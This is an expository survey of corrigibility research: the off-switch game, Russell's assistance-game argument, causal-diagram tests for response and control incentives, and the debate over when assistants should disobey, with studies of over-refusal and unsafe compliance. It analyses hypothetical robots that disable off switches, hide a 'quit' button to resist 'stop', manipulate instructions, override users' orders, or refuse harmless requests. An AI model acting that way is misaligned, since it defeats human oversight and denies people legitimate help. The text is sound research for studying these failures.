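π′ is the slope of π, or how fast H becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is a decision by H that overrides what R would have done alone. If μ is positive, R would have acted, so H corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, R would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by letting it go ahead. The formula comes from an identity for normal distributions, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The left-hand side is the value of waiting. Subtracting the value of R's best alternative, which is μ or 0, leaves Δ.

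For a rational H, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0 and is flat everywhere else. Its average slope is therefore the density of R's belief at U = 0, which is 0.352 / 2 = 0.176. Multiplying this by σ² = 4 gives 0.704. H corrects R whenever U is negative, which has a probability of 0.309. Subtracting this from 0.704 gives 0.395, or 0.396 without rounding, as before.

The first term is what R gains because H's decisions depend on U. The second term, |μ|Pr(correction), is what R would expect to lose if H corrected it just as often but at random. If H were no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, the first term would be zero or negative, and R would never have a reason to wait.

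The table shows how Δ depends on R's belief when H is rational.

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Mean 3 | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

The incentive to defer grows as R becomes less certain and shrinks as R becomes more optimistic about the action. The results are the same for means of −1 and −3, where R's best alternative is to switch itself off.

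If H is noisily rational instead of rational, H allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). With β = 1 and the same belief as before (mean 1, standard deviation 2), the average slope falls to 0.140, the probability of a correction rises to 0.352, and Δ falls from 0.40 to 0.21.

In this model, we can work out exactly how erratic H can be before R should stop waiting for her. Suppose μ is positive, and compare an action worth u with one worth −u. R thinks the good action is exp(2μu/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. H, however, is exp(u/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. If she stops the bad one she saves u, and if she stops the good one she loses u. Stopping therefore does more good than harm if u/β is greater than 2μu/σ². The u cancels out, so the same condition holds for every pair of actions. Allowing for a negative μ in the same way, R should wait for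 H if

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, R should wait as long as β is below 2. A person with β = 2 makes the wrong choice 38% of the time when the difference is 1 and 27% of the time when it is 2. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which is more like the car example, β must be below 0.05, and almost nobody is that reliable. If the mean is 0, R expects acting and not acting to be equally good, so it should wait for anyone whose decisions are even slightly better than random.

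Noisy rationality is a generous assumption because it means H rarely makes a mistake when a lot is at stake. In reality, even a careful person can make a mistake because the consequences are hard to see or because R knows something she doesn't.

### A robot that is certain

Suppose R is certain that U has a particular value. We can find Δ directly from its definition. If U is positive, R's best alternative is to act, so

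Δ = π(U)U − U = −U(1 − π(U))

If U is negative, R's best alternative is to switch itself off, so

Δ = π(U)U

When the robot is certain of the goal, Δ, its incentive to defer to the human H, is 0 if H always makes the right decision and negative if there is any chance that she won't. (The paper appears to print these two cases the wrong way round, but this does not affect its conclusion.) Such a robot is at best indifferent to the off switch, and will disable it if it thinks H might use it wrongly.

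Suppose two assistants both expect cancelling the hotel room to be worth 2. The first is certain that it is worth exactly 2, while the second thinks it might be worth +10 or −30, as before. H makes mistakes 10% of the time. For the first assistant, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than 2, so it cancels the room. For the second, waiting is worth 8 − 1.4 = 6.6, which is more than 2, so it asks her. The assistants differ only in their uncertainty, and the second asks only because it thinks her answer could show that it was about to do something harmful.

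R's incentive to defer therefore depends on both its own uncertainty and H's competence, and can disappear if either is missing. The game doesn't specify how long R stays uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model R can learn about U only from H's use of the switch. If R had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

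### What deference costs the designer

A robot that knows nothing about what people want can't do anything useful for them, even if its uncertainty makes it more deferential.

To study this trade-off, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who programs R for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how U varies among customers, and R will also receive a noisy reading of its own customer's U. The designer could make R more deferential by programming it to believe the reading is noisier than it is. R would then rely on the reading less and remain more uncertain about U.

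In the numerical results, making R more uncertain does increase Δ. But R produces the most value for the customer, on average, when it is exactly as uncertain as Bayes' rule would make it, given the true amount of noise. If the designer makes R more uncertain than that, R defers more but produces less value on average.

The hotel example shows how this can happen. Suppose H gives the wrong answer 45% of the time. R should then cancel the room without asking her, because cancelling is worth 2 and asking is worth 8 − 14 × 0.45 = 1.7. But suppose the designer has made R overestimate the chance that the room is for H's mother, at 0.25 instead of 0.2. R now values cancelling at 0 and asking at 0.75, so it asks. H loses 0.3 on average, because R has left the decision to someone who often gets it wrong. If the designer had pushed the estimate up to 0.3, R would have valued cancelling at −2 and asking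 at −0.2, so it would have switched itself off without helping H.

If R has only one possible action and H never makes mistakes, extra uncertainty doesn't reduce the value R produces, because waiting is already the best choice. It can reduce that value when R has several actions to choose from, because H can veto R's proposal but can't suggest a better one. Suppose that one of ten possible actions is worth +10 and the other nine are harmful. R produces a value of 10 if it can identify the good action. If it has no idea which one is good, it proposes one at random, and H vetoes it nine times out of ten. The vetoes protect H from harm, but R produces a value of only 1 on average.

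The paper's results with larger sets of actions follow the same pattern. The more options R has, the more value the designer gives up for a given level of Δ. The paper concludes that giving AI systems an incentive to accept oversight will probably become harder as their decisions become more complex. The evidence comes from calculations on a very simple model, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real system.

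Their advice is to represent the uncertainty accurately. An overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so a designer can't freely choose how much the robot defers. If R has good evidence about what H wants, an accurate belief will leave little uncertainty, and R will have only a weak incentive to defer.

### Russell's general case

Stuart Russell used the same reasoning to argue for changing how people build AI in general. He makes the argument most fully in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. AI researchers have mostly worked within what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and build a machine to achieve it. Control theory, statistics, operations research and economics follow the same pattern. Russell thinks this model will not work for more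 capable machines, because we can rarely specify what we want completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games.

Russell's example is the software that selects content for social media, which is typically designed to maximise clicks or something similar. One way to do that is to show people what they like, but he argues that software with a long-term objective will also learn to change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict, which the objective does not penalise.

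Russell traces the mistake to applying our definition of human intelligence to machines. A person is intelligent to the extent that her actions can be expected to achieve her objectives. This definition is reasonable for people because they, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Russell proposes that we should instead want machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Because those objectives are in us, the machine will necessarily be uncertain about them.

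*Human Compatible* turns this into three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell published an early version in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he explained that such a machine would benefit from being switched off, because a person would do it to prevent something contrary to human values.

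*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. Russell argues that the main difference between the two models is that, in the new one, the machine keeps receiving information from people about their preferences while it is running. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly. Russell finds this surprising, since a system that recommends medical treatment, for instance, can't know in advance what the patient, the family and the hospital each want. The standard model remains as a special case for tasks in which people can specify everything that matters.

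In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell prefers this approach to trying to confine a machine whose objectives conflict with ours. He considers two ways of confining one. The first is to seal the machine behind a firewall and let it only answer questions, but nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. The second is to restrict its behaviour with enforceable rules, which he compares to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. Both leave the machine with a reason to try to get around its restrictions, whereas in the off-switch game R leaves the switch alone because doing so serves its own objective.

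He lists several results in support of this. Under certain assumptions about its prior, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. A robot that is uncertain about human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off, and in general will defer to them. It will also tend to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about a person's preferences, it can help by giving her more options.

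The second of these claims is too strong as he states it, because the theorem requires a rational H as well as an uncertain R. In the hotel example, R is just as uncertain at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 0, but it no longer has an incentive to wait. Russell describes human irrationality as one of the main open problems. If someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumed she was rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. The machine needs a model of how people think, including how they break a large task into smaller ones, before it can work out what they want from what they do.

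People's preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve what a person wants now or what she will want in ten years. R might also be able to make H easier to satisfy by gradually influencing what she wants, as the social media software does with its users. The off-switch game excludes this possibility by fixing U before R moves. Russell regards it as a practical problem that designers still have to solve, along with how a machine should act when its decisions affect many people.

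Russell thinks building machines on these principles also means removing the assumption of a fixed, known objective from each area of AI, including search, planning and reinforcement learning. Researchers in each area would have to work out how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty and how the machine should learn about human preferences while it is running.

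## How to tell from a causal diagram whether an agent is incentivised to respond

So far we have determined whether R would respond to H by calculating the value of each option. This requires numbers for the payoffs, R's prior and H's reliability, which the designer of a real assistant rarely has. She is more likely to know what affects what, for instance that the assistant reads the user's messages and that its score depends on how many files it deletes. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram of these relationships is sometimes enough to rule out an incentive to respond, whatever the numbers are.

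### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent maximises. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent sees the value of the node the arrow comes from before it chooses.

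The photograph example has four nodes: H's wishes (θ), her instruction, R's decision and the utility. The arrows are

θ → instruction → decision → utility, and θ → utility

H's wishes (θ) affect what she types, R reads the message before it decides, and the value of the result depends on both R's decision and H's wishes. There is no arrow from θ to the decision because R can't see θ. H is part of the environment in this diagram, with a fixed way of choosing her messages, as in the hidden-goal model.

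The diagram leaves out how likely H is to type "stop" and how much she would mind losing her edited copies. Many models with different numbers therefore share the same diagram.

To check whether a policy responds to a variable, we intervene on the variable, which means that we imagine changing that one node by hand and follow the effects along the arrows. If we replace H's silence with "stop" while her wishes stay the same, we are intervening on the instruction. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some value x and some setting ε of the background factors for which

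D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D(ε) is the agent's normal decision and D_x(ε) is its decision when we set the variable to x. If even one optimal policy ignores the variable, the objective gives the agent no reason to respond to it.

R can respond to a variable it doesn't see, as long as information about that variable can reach its decision. R never sees θ, for example, but it does see a message that θ affects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced response incentives partly because an older concept, the observation incentive, left out this requirement. An agent has an observation incentive for any variable it would gain from seeing, so a pilot would have one for her altitude even if her altimeter were broken beyond repair.

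### When one variable carries information about another

The test for a response incentive depends on whether an observation could give the agent useful new information. We can often work this out from the diagram's arrows using a rule called d-separation.

Suppose H's laptop has become slow. A large photograph collection fills the disk, and a full disk slows the laptop (photographs → disk → speed). The size of the collection helps us predict the laptop's speed, but it adds nothing once we know how full the disk is. This arrangement is called a chain, and knowing its middle node blocks the path between its ends.

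A full disk also triggers a low-space warning, which forms a fork (warning ← disk → speed). The warning is a clue to the speed because both depend on the disk, although neither affects the other. Checking the disk blocks this path too.

A collider works the other way round. An old processor can also make the laptop slow (disk → speed ← processor). We can't infer anything about the processor's age from the state of the disk alone. But if we know that the laptop is slow and then find that the disk is half empty, an old processor becomes more likely. The path is blocked until we learn about the middle node, or about something it affects, such as H's complaints.

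Paths can run with or against the arrows. A path is blocked if we know the middle node of a chain or fork on it, or if it has a collider and we know neither the collider's middle node nor anything downstream of that node. If every path between two nodes is blocked, the nodes are d-separated given what we know, and learning about one gives us no more information about the other.

### The test

The test has three steps.

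1. Take each of the agent's observations in turn. Check whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from the utility nodes that the decision can affect.
2. If they do, the observation can't help the agent choose, so delete its arrow into the decision.
3. In the diagram that is left, look for a path that follows the arrows from the variable we are interested in to the decision.

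For an observation W, the condition in the first step is

W ⊥ Uᴰ | (Paᴰ ∪ {D}) \ {W}

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", Uᴰ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision D, and Paᴰ is the set of everything the agent observes. We treat the decision as known because an observation always affects utility through the decision if the agent acts on it. The question is whether the agent has a reason to act on it in the first place.

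If the third step finds no path, no model with this diagram has a response incentive on the variable. Everitt and colleagues prove this by showing that some optimal policy uses only the observations that survive the second step, and without a path the variable can't affect them. If there is a path, at least one model with this diagram has a response incentive on the variable. They prove this by constructing a model in which useful information travels along the path and every optimal policy has to use it.

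Their main example is a hypothetical university that uses software to predict applicants' grades. The software is given each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of her education, which affects her grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The first two steps therefore delete the arrow from gender to the prediction and keep the one from high school. This leaves the path race → high school → prediction, so the software can have an incentive to respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs. If the university removes high school from the inputs, the incentive disappears.

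A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a person's race or gender would have changed it. Everitt and colleagues show that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive, so a designer who wants to prevent this looks for arrows to cut. They also remark that it may be desirable for an AI system to have the same kind of incentive to respond to its shutdown button. The same test applies, so a designer who wants an assistant to follow instructions has to make sure that the diagram contains the right arrows.

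### Applying it to an assistant

R's only observation is H's instruction. There are two paths from the instruction to the utility. One runs through R's decision and is blocked because we treat the decision as known. The other is the fork instruction ← θ → utility. This path is open because R can't see θ, so R can learn something about its reward from the instruction. The arrow from the instruction to the decision therefore stays in the diagram, and R can have an incentive to respond to both the instruction and θ.

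Now suppose R has a fixed objective, such as one point for every file it deletes. H's wishes no longer affect R's utility, so we delete the arrow from θ to the utility. The only remaining path from the instruction to the utility runs through the decision, which blocks it. The instruction is therefore useless to R, so the second step deletes the arrow from the instruction to the decision, and nothing reaches the decision any more. The table shows the effects of this change and some others.

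| Change to the diagram | Can the instruction help R choose? | What R can have an incentive to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The instruction and θ |
| Delete θ → utility (R has a fixed objective) | No | Neither |
| Delete θ → instruction (H types at random) | No | Neither |
| Add θ → decision (R can see what H wants) | No | θ only |
| Delete θ → utility and add instruction → utility (R has a fixed objective, but H can enforce her instruction) | Yes | The instruction and θ |

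In the third row, R is still unsure of θ, but H's messages are no longer evidence about it. In the fourth row, R serves H's wishes directly and doesn't need her messages, so it would carry on if she typed "stop" by accident.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) applies the test to a CIRL game with three time steps. Because the theorem covers only one decision, the example starts after H has acted twice and R once, so that only R's second action is left to choose. The path from H's reward parameter through her second action to R's second action remains in the diagram, so R can have an incentive to act on what H wants.

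### Strength and direction

The test can prove that an agent has no incentive to respond, but it can only show that such an incentive is possible. In the original photograph example, the diagram is the same for a careful H (β = 0.5) and an erratic H (β = 5), but R stops deleting only when the careful H types "stop". Seeing the careful H's message raises R's expected score from 0.40 to about 0.70, and every optimal policy responds to it. Seeing the erratic H's message adds nothing, because R would finish the job whatever she typed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out designs than for confirming that one will work.

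The test also can't show whether R will obey, because a policy that does the opposite of every order is still responsive. Such a policy could even be optimal if H and R had settled on a code in which "stop" means "carry on".

The last row of the table is more worrying. R gets one point per file, and H can close the program. As we saw, once she types "stop", R can expect 700 points if it carries on and 990 if it first hides the "quit" button. If she types nothing and leaves the program alone, carrying on earns it 1,000. R's best policy is to hide the button if she types "stop" and otherwise to carry on. R therefore has a response incentive on the instruction, but it responds by resisting. This is one reason to want a separate condition such as Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability, which also requires obedience.

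### Incentives to influence the instruction

A different kind of incentive concerns what the agent would use its decision to change. Everitt and colleagues call it an instrumental control incentive. Imagine that the agent could choose its effect on a variable X separately from all its other effects. If that choice would make a difference to its utility, it has a control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d for which

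E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent has observed. Here U is the agent's total utility under its policy, and U_{X_d} is what the utility would be if X changed as though the agent had chosen d, with everything else following from its actual decision.

A control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to a utility node. For example, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but it has no control incentive on the resignation if none of its moves could cause it.

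Russell's example of social media software that maximises clicks meets the condition, because posts change users' opinions and their opinions affect what they click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the software instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, which removes the path through the changed opinions. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. One way to ensure that is to train the model on posts shown to people one at a time.

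In the photograph diagram, R can't influence H's instruction because she gives it before R decides. A real assistant acts many times, and what it does early on can affect what H says later. It might choose which thumbnails to show her while it works. Treat this as the decision we are studying, and take R's later rule for responding to her as given. The diagram now contains

thumbnails → instruction → deletion → utility

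so a control incentive on the instruction is possible. The second half of this path, from the instruction through R's later decision to the utility, is also what gives R a reason to respond to H. If R can act before H gives an instruction that it has a reason to follow, it may therefore also have a reason to influence that instruction.

This isn't necessarily bad. R could show H an edited picture beside the original and ask if she wants to keep both, which would influence her instruction by making it more informative. A robot that scored a point per file could show her only the true duplicates, so that she never thought of typing "stop". The path is the same in both cases, so the test can't distinguish a helpful question from manipulation. Likewise, in the off-switch game, the path from R's decision through the state of the switch exists whether R gains by disabling the switch or by leaving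 it alone.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that is closer to what people mean when they accuse someone of manipulation. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of path exists in the diagram, but the path alone doesn't establish intention either.

Some designs remove the path to the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) compares two diagrams containing a "delicate" part of the world that the agent should have no reason to influence. The agent can have a control incentive on the delicate part if an arrow runs from that part to the reward, but not if the arrow is missing. For an assistant, we can't cut every path from the instruction to the reward, because R would then have no reason to follow the instruction.

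*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to consider only the immediate results of each action, including approval from an overseer, who can take the longer term into account. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can have one only on the next state and the reward and approval that come with it. An assistant trained this way would have no control incentive on an instruction several steps away, but it could still have one on the overseer's approval.

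An agent with no control incentive on a variable may still change it as a side effect, which the definition ignores. Carey and colleagues add that one variable can act as a proxy for another. If R has an incentive to keep H calm, and H gives fewer orders when she is calm, R may behave just as if it had an incentive to prevent her orders.

### More than one decision

A single decision node is enough to model a grade predictor, or an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start. If an agent makes several separate decisions, the proofs don't directly apply. Suppose R writes a note and then gives an answer, and can see a tossed coin both times. It scores 1 if its answer matches the coin. R could copy the coin into its note and then the note into its answer, or it could leave the note blank and look at the coin again. So although R can see the coin at its first decision and the coin is relevant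 to the score, R gains nothing from seeing it that early.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, solved part of this problem. The value of information is the amount by which an agent's best expected utility rises if it can observe a variable. They proved that an observation of a chance node can have positive value, in at least one model with the diagram, exactly when its arrow survives the deletion step. The step has to be repeated, because deleting one useless arrow can make another useless. The problem must also be soluble, which means that the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always meets this condition.

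They then applied the result to the supervised robot of Milli and colleagues. No arrow needs deleting, so each order can be valuable to the robot. The same is true for CIRL, where the person's actions also affect the world directly. van Merwijk and colleagues provide free software that runs the test. They left response and control incentives over several decisions to future work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) also studies the value of information, but without assuming solubility.

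These results all depend on drawing the diagram correctly. Everitt and colleagues note that the designer often knows the relevant arrows because she chose the agent's inputs and objective. It is less obvious how many agents there are. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines a common type of learning system in which a critic learns to estimate how good each action is and an actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Someone who drew this system as a single agent could wrongly conclude that it has no incentive to influence the state of the world or its reward. The correct diagram has two agents, and the paper notes that the single-agent definition of a control incentive doesn't apply to it.

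An assistance game also has two agents. The diagrams here avoid the problem by fixing H's behaviour in advance, so they don't show how H might change her instructions after seeing how R interprets them.

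## The case that an assistant should sometimes disobey

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a driverless car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler who is riding alone. Milli and colleagues add that a car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident, as a car that obeyed every order would.

Adults give mistaken orders too. An assistant that carries out every order repeats all of H's mistakes, so it can never do better than her orders. It might do better if it worked out what she wants and acted on that. "Do What I Mean" software applied this idea around 1970, when it tried to correct programmers' errors by guessing what they had intended. Milli and colleagues later turned the idea into a model that shows what H loses when an assistant always obeys.

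### A game of orders

In each round, R sees the situation and H's order, and then chooses any action. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. H knows θ, but R can learn about it only from her orders. H is noisily rational. For most of the paper, R's action has no effect on the next situation, so R has no reason to try actions just to learn from them.

As before, obedience is the probability that R follows H's order. The paper also defines R's autonomy advantage in each round n:

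autonomy advantage Aₙ = E[reward from R's action − reward from H's order]

When R obeys, the two rewards are the same, so R can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The paper's symbol for this advantage is Δ, but the advantage is different from the incentive to defer.

Suppose H tells R each week which of two trains to book for her, one fast and one cheap. The one she prefers is worth 1 more to her than the other. R starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either. If β = 1, she orders the wrong train about 27% of the time, and an R that always obeys will keep booking the wrong train at that rate however long it works for her.

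An R that infers her preference does better. Each order for the fast train multiplies the odds that she prefers speed by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each order for the cheap train divides them by the same number. R therefore books whichever train she has ordered more often. If she orders fast, fast and then cheap, R books the fast train again. Over all possible sequences of orders, R has an 18% chance of booking the wrong train in the third week and about a 5% chance in the eleventh. R has no information about H beyond her orders, but it uses all of them, and over time her correct orders outnumber her mistakes.

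### When disobedience pays

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible R acts on the average value of θ under its current belief, and that its advantage over a robot that always obeys is never negative. Obeying is always one of R's options, so R does something else only if it expects to gain by it. The proof assumes that R has the right prior and the right model of H's mistakes.

The best R always obeys if and only if H is rational. If H never makes mistakes, R can rule out every θ under which one of her orders was not the best action. Her latest order is then the best action under every remaining θ, and so also under their average. If H makes mistakes and R's prior includes the true θ, R will eventually learn enough to recognise some of her mistakes.

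In the long run, with any estimation method that converges on the true θ, R's advantage approaches the amount H loses through her mistakes, and its obedience approaches the share of her orders that are correct. In the train example, R ends up gaining 0.27 per trip and obeying 73% of her orders.

R can eventually gain more by disobeying an erratic person, but it takes longer to learn what she wants. At β = 5, H orders the wrong train 45% of the time, so R could eventually gain 0.45 per trip. In the eleventh week, though, R still has about a 37% chance of booking the wrong train, so its advantage over obeying is only 0.08 per trip. With the more careful H, the advantage is already 0.22 by that week.

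Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions, ten features and random weights. R earned more than a blindly obedient robot. As R saw more orders, its advantage rose towards the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed H only when her order was best. When H was more erratic, the advantage rose more slowly but ended up higher.

### How the method of estimation changes obedience

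Calculating a full belief about θ can take a lot of computation, so the R in these simulations instead used the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the value of θ that makes H's orders most probable. The MLE ignores R's prior.

Using the MLE makes R more obedient at the start. In the photograph example, R kept deleting files after an erratic H typed "stop", because its prior favoured finishing the job. But H was more likely to type "stop" if she wanted to keep her edited copies (0.60) than if she only wanted space (0.45), so an R that used the MLE would stop. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that, when H is noisily rational, a robot that uses the MLE will obey her first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would.

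Having the wrong value of β also doesn't change what this R does, because it multiplies all of the estimated weights by the same number and the best action stays the same. With photographs, "stop" is better evidence for the edits at both β = 0.5 and β = 5, so R stops in either case. But an R that uses its full belief needs to know how reliable H is. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the "optimal" method may not be the best in practice. Their result still requires H's mistakes to follow the noisily rational formula for some value of β, and they acknowledge that real people's mistakes don't.

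### When R's model leaves something out

Suppose H uses a wheelchair, and the only train with a ramp is slower and more expensive than the others. R's model includes only speed and price, and R assumes she prefers fast, cheap trains. The train with the ramp is then never the best choice, no matter how R weighs speed against price. R therefore treats every order for it as a mistake and books another train, even if H orders it every week for a year.

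Milli and colleagues call an order like this dominated, and no robot that acts on an estimate of θ will obey it. In their simulations, an R whose model was missing features obeyed less than one with the correct model. Its advantage could become negative, meaning H would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot.

Superfluous features had the opposite effect. Suppose R also keeps track of the colour of each train, which H doesn't care about. Colour gives R another possible explanation for a surprising order, so R is slower to dismiss the order as a mistake. After enough orders, R learns that colour has a weight of about zero. In the simulations, an R with superfluous features obeyed more often than an R with the correct model. It still did better than a blindly obedient R and eventually reached the maximum advantage. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore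 err on the side of including extra ones.

The paper also proposes a way for R to check its own model. R obeys H for a trial period and, for each order, works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. If R uses the MLE and has the right features, it should find that it would almost always have obeyed, provided dominated orders are rare. If the fraction of orders it would have obeyed is well below 1, R is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own estimate. With a trial period of ten orders, this R did better than the unchecked version when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

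If H orders the train with the ramp in nine weeks out of ten, R fails the check and keeps obeying her. But if the fast train had been the one with the ramp, her orders would have looked just like those of someone who prefers speed, and R would have passed the check. If the railway then moved the ramp to a slow train, R would start overriding her.

### When the machine can see a danger

In this model, H knows everything about the world that R knows. The case for disobedience is stronger when R knows something H doesn't. For example, a guide dog should refuse to step into the road if a car is coming, because its handler can't see the car.

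*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who can block them. The leader can tell which actions reach the goal, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The follower gains 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking any other. Its best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey otherwise. If the leader can reach the goal safely from the start, the pair will get there.

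Their model also contains "safety traps", groups of states from which no safe action leads to the goal. In a trap, the leader can keep proposing harmful actions and the follower can keep blocking them forever. The follower prefers this to reaching the goal because it scores a point for each block. This problem comes from rewarding refusal itself. In an assistance game, R receives H's reward, so it gains nothing from a refusal that doesn't help her.

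Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems limited to strict obedience can contribute less to a team. An assistant should track standing goals such as the person's safety, interpret her immediate request, infer how she plans to achieve it and check the plan for conflicts. If it finds one, it can propose an alternative or ask a question, and override her if necessary. For example, a guide robot might notice that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a dangerous crossing, and suggest another way. Mirsky recommends starting with settings where the machine and its users have fully aligned objectives, and leaving ultimate control with the designers.

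Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, take a middle position. They want a machine to give reasons whenever it refuses, and people to be able to overrule some refusals. A user who accepts liability could overrule a refusal that protects only her, or one based on law or ethics. She could overrule a refusal that protects the machine or its schedule only in an emergency, and could not overrule one that protects bystanders. The paper is inconsistent about the guide dog, because it says at one point that the owner cannot overrule the dog, but its general rule for dangers to the user would allow it.

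### Measuring justified refusal

A robot can keep H safe by refusing everything, so a useful test has to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful obedience. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces a simulation that counts both, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. The robot receives orders, each with a noisy estimate of its risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four ways (plainly, with an explanation, with empathy or with a constructive suggestion), ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Its reward depends on progress, safety and simulated human trust.

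A robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of risky orders, compared with 26% for one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold. Four kinds of trained robot caused harm on 1.3% to 1.9% of risky orders with the types of user they had trained on, and on 8.3% to 11.4% with unfamiliar users and disturbed conditions. The safest had a rule that blocked it from complying when the risk was high. According to the abstract, this rule eliminates unsafe compliance, but the robot still caused harm on 1.3% of risky orders with familiar types of user and 8.3% under the harder conditions. It also refused more often under the harder conditions, 31 times per episode instead of 16.

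When the researchers removed their standard robot's options to ask for clarification and propose an alternative, its rate of harm with familiar users rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Its F1 score, which falls if a robot refuses harmless orders or obeys ones it should refuse, dropped from 0.81 to 0.46. A robot that can only obey or refuse is therefore a poor model of a good assistant.

Kuzmenko and Shvai based the simulated trust on a survey of 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine. On a seven-point scale, respondents' average trust was 2.8 for robots that obeyed dangerous orders, 6.1 for robots that refused with empathy, and 6.2 for robots that offered a safer alternative. Every order in the survey was clearly risky, so the survey didn't measure how people would react to a robot that wrongly refused a harmless one.

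*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether current AI models refuse when they should. It gave six models ordinary instructions that were dangerous because of something in the scene, such as putting away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models carried out the dangerous action in 14% of trials when they answered questions in a chat, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The increase came entirely from the three models whose weights are public. In 73% of all unsafe trials, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

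If a model refused, a simulated operator insisted up to three times without saying anything new about the hazard. The models gave in about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. For an assistant that knows about a danger and thinks H doesn't, a repeated order is very weak evidence that the action is safe. The safest models also seemed too cautious about harmless versions of the tasks.

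*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot's grippers. In 612 trials with a real robot, six of them refused 18% of the time. None of these models has public weights, which makes it harder to attribute Alt's result to public weights alone. The causes also seem to differ, because the most common failure on the real robot was misidentifying the object, and a model that doesn't notice a danger can't refuse for the right reason, even if it is willing to disobey.

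### The reply: orders exist to correct the machine

H often gives an order because she thinks R's judgement is wrong. If R uses that same judgement to decide whether to obey, her order will have the least effect when she most needs it to work. The wheelchair user who repeats her order for a year is in this position.

Milli and colleagues largely accept this. They think a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong, so they want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, though in the long term they want robots to decide intelligently when to obey.

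Even a small chance of a bad model can outweigh the benefits of disobedience. Suppose the train with the ramp is worth 5 more to H than either of the others. With the right model, R eventually gains 0.27 per trip by overriding her mistakes. If its model leaves out ramps, it loses about 5 per trip. If the chance of this omission is more than about 5% and R can't check its model, H is better off with a blindly obedient assistant. A ten-week trial would reveal the problem with the trains, but a trial may not be possible with an off switch, because H may only ever need to press it once.

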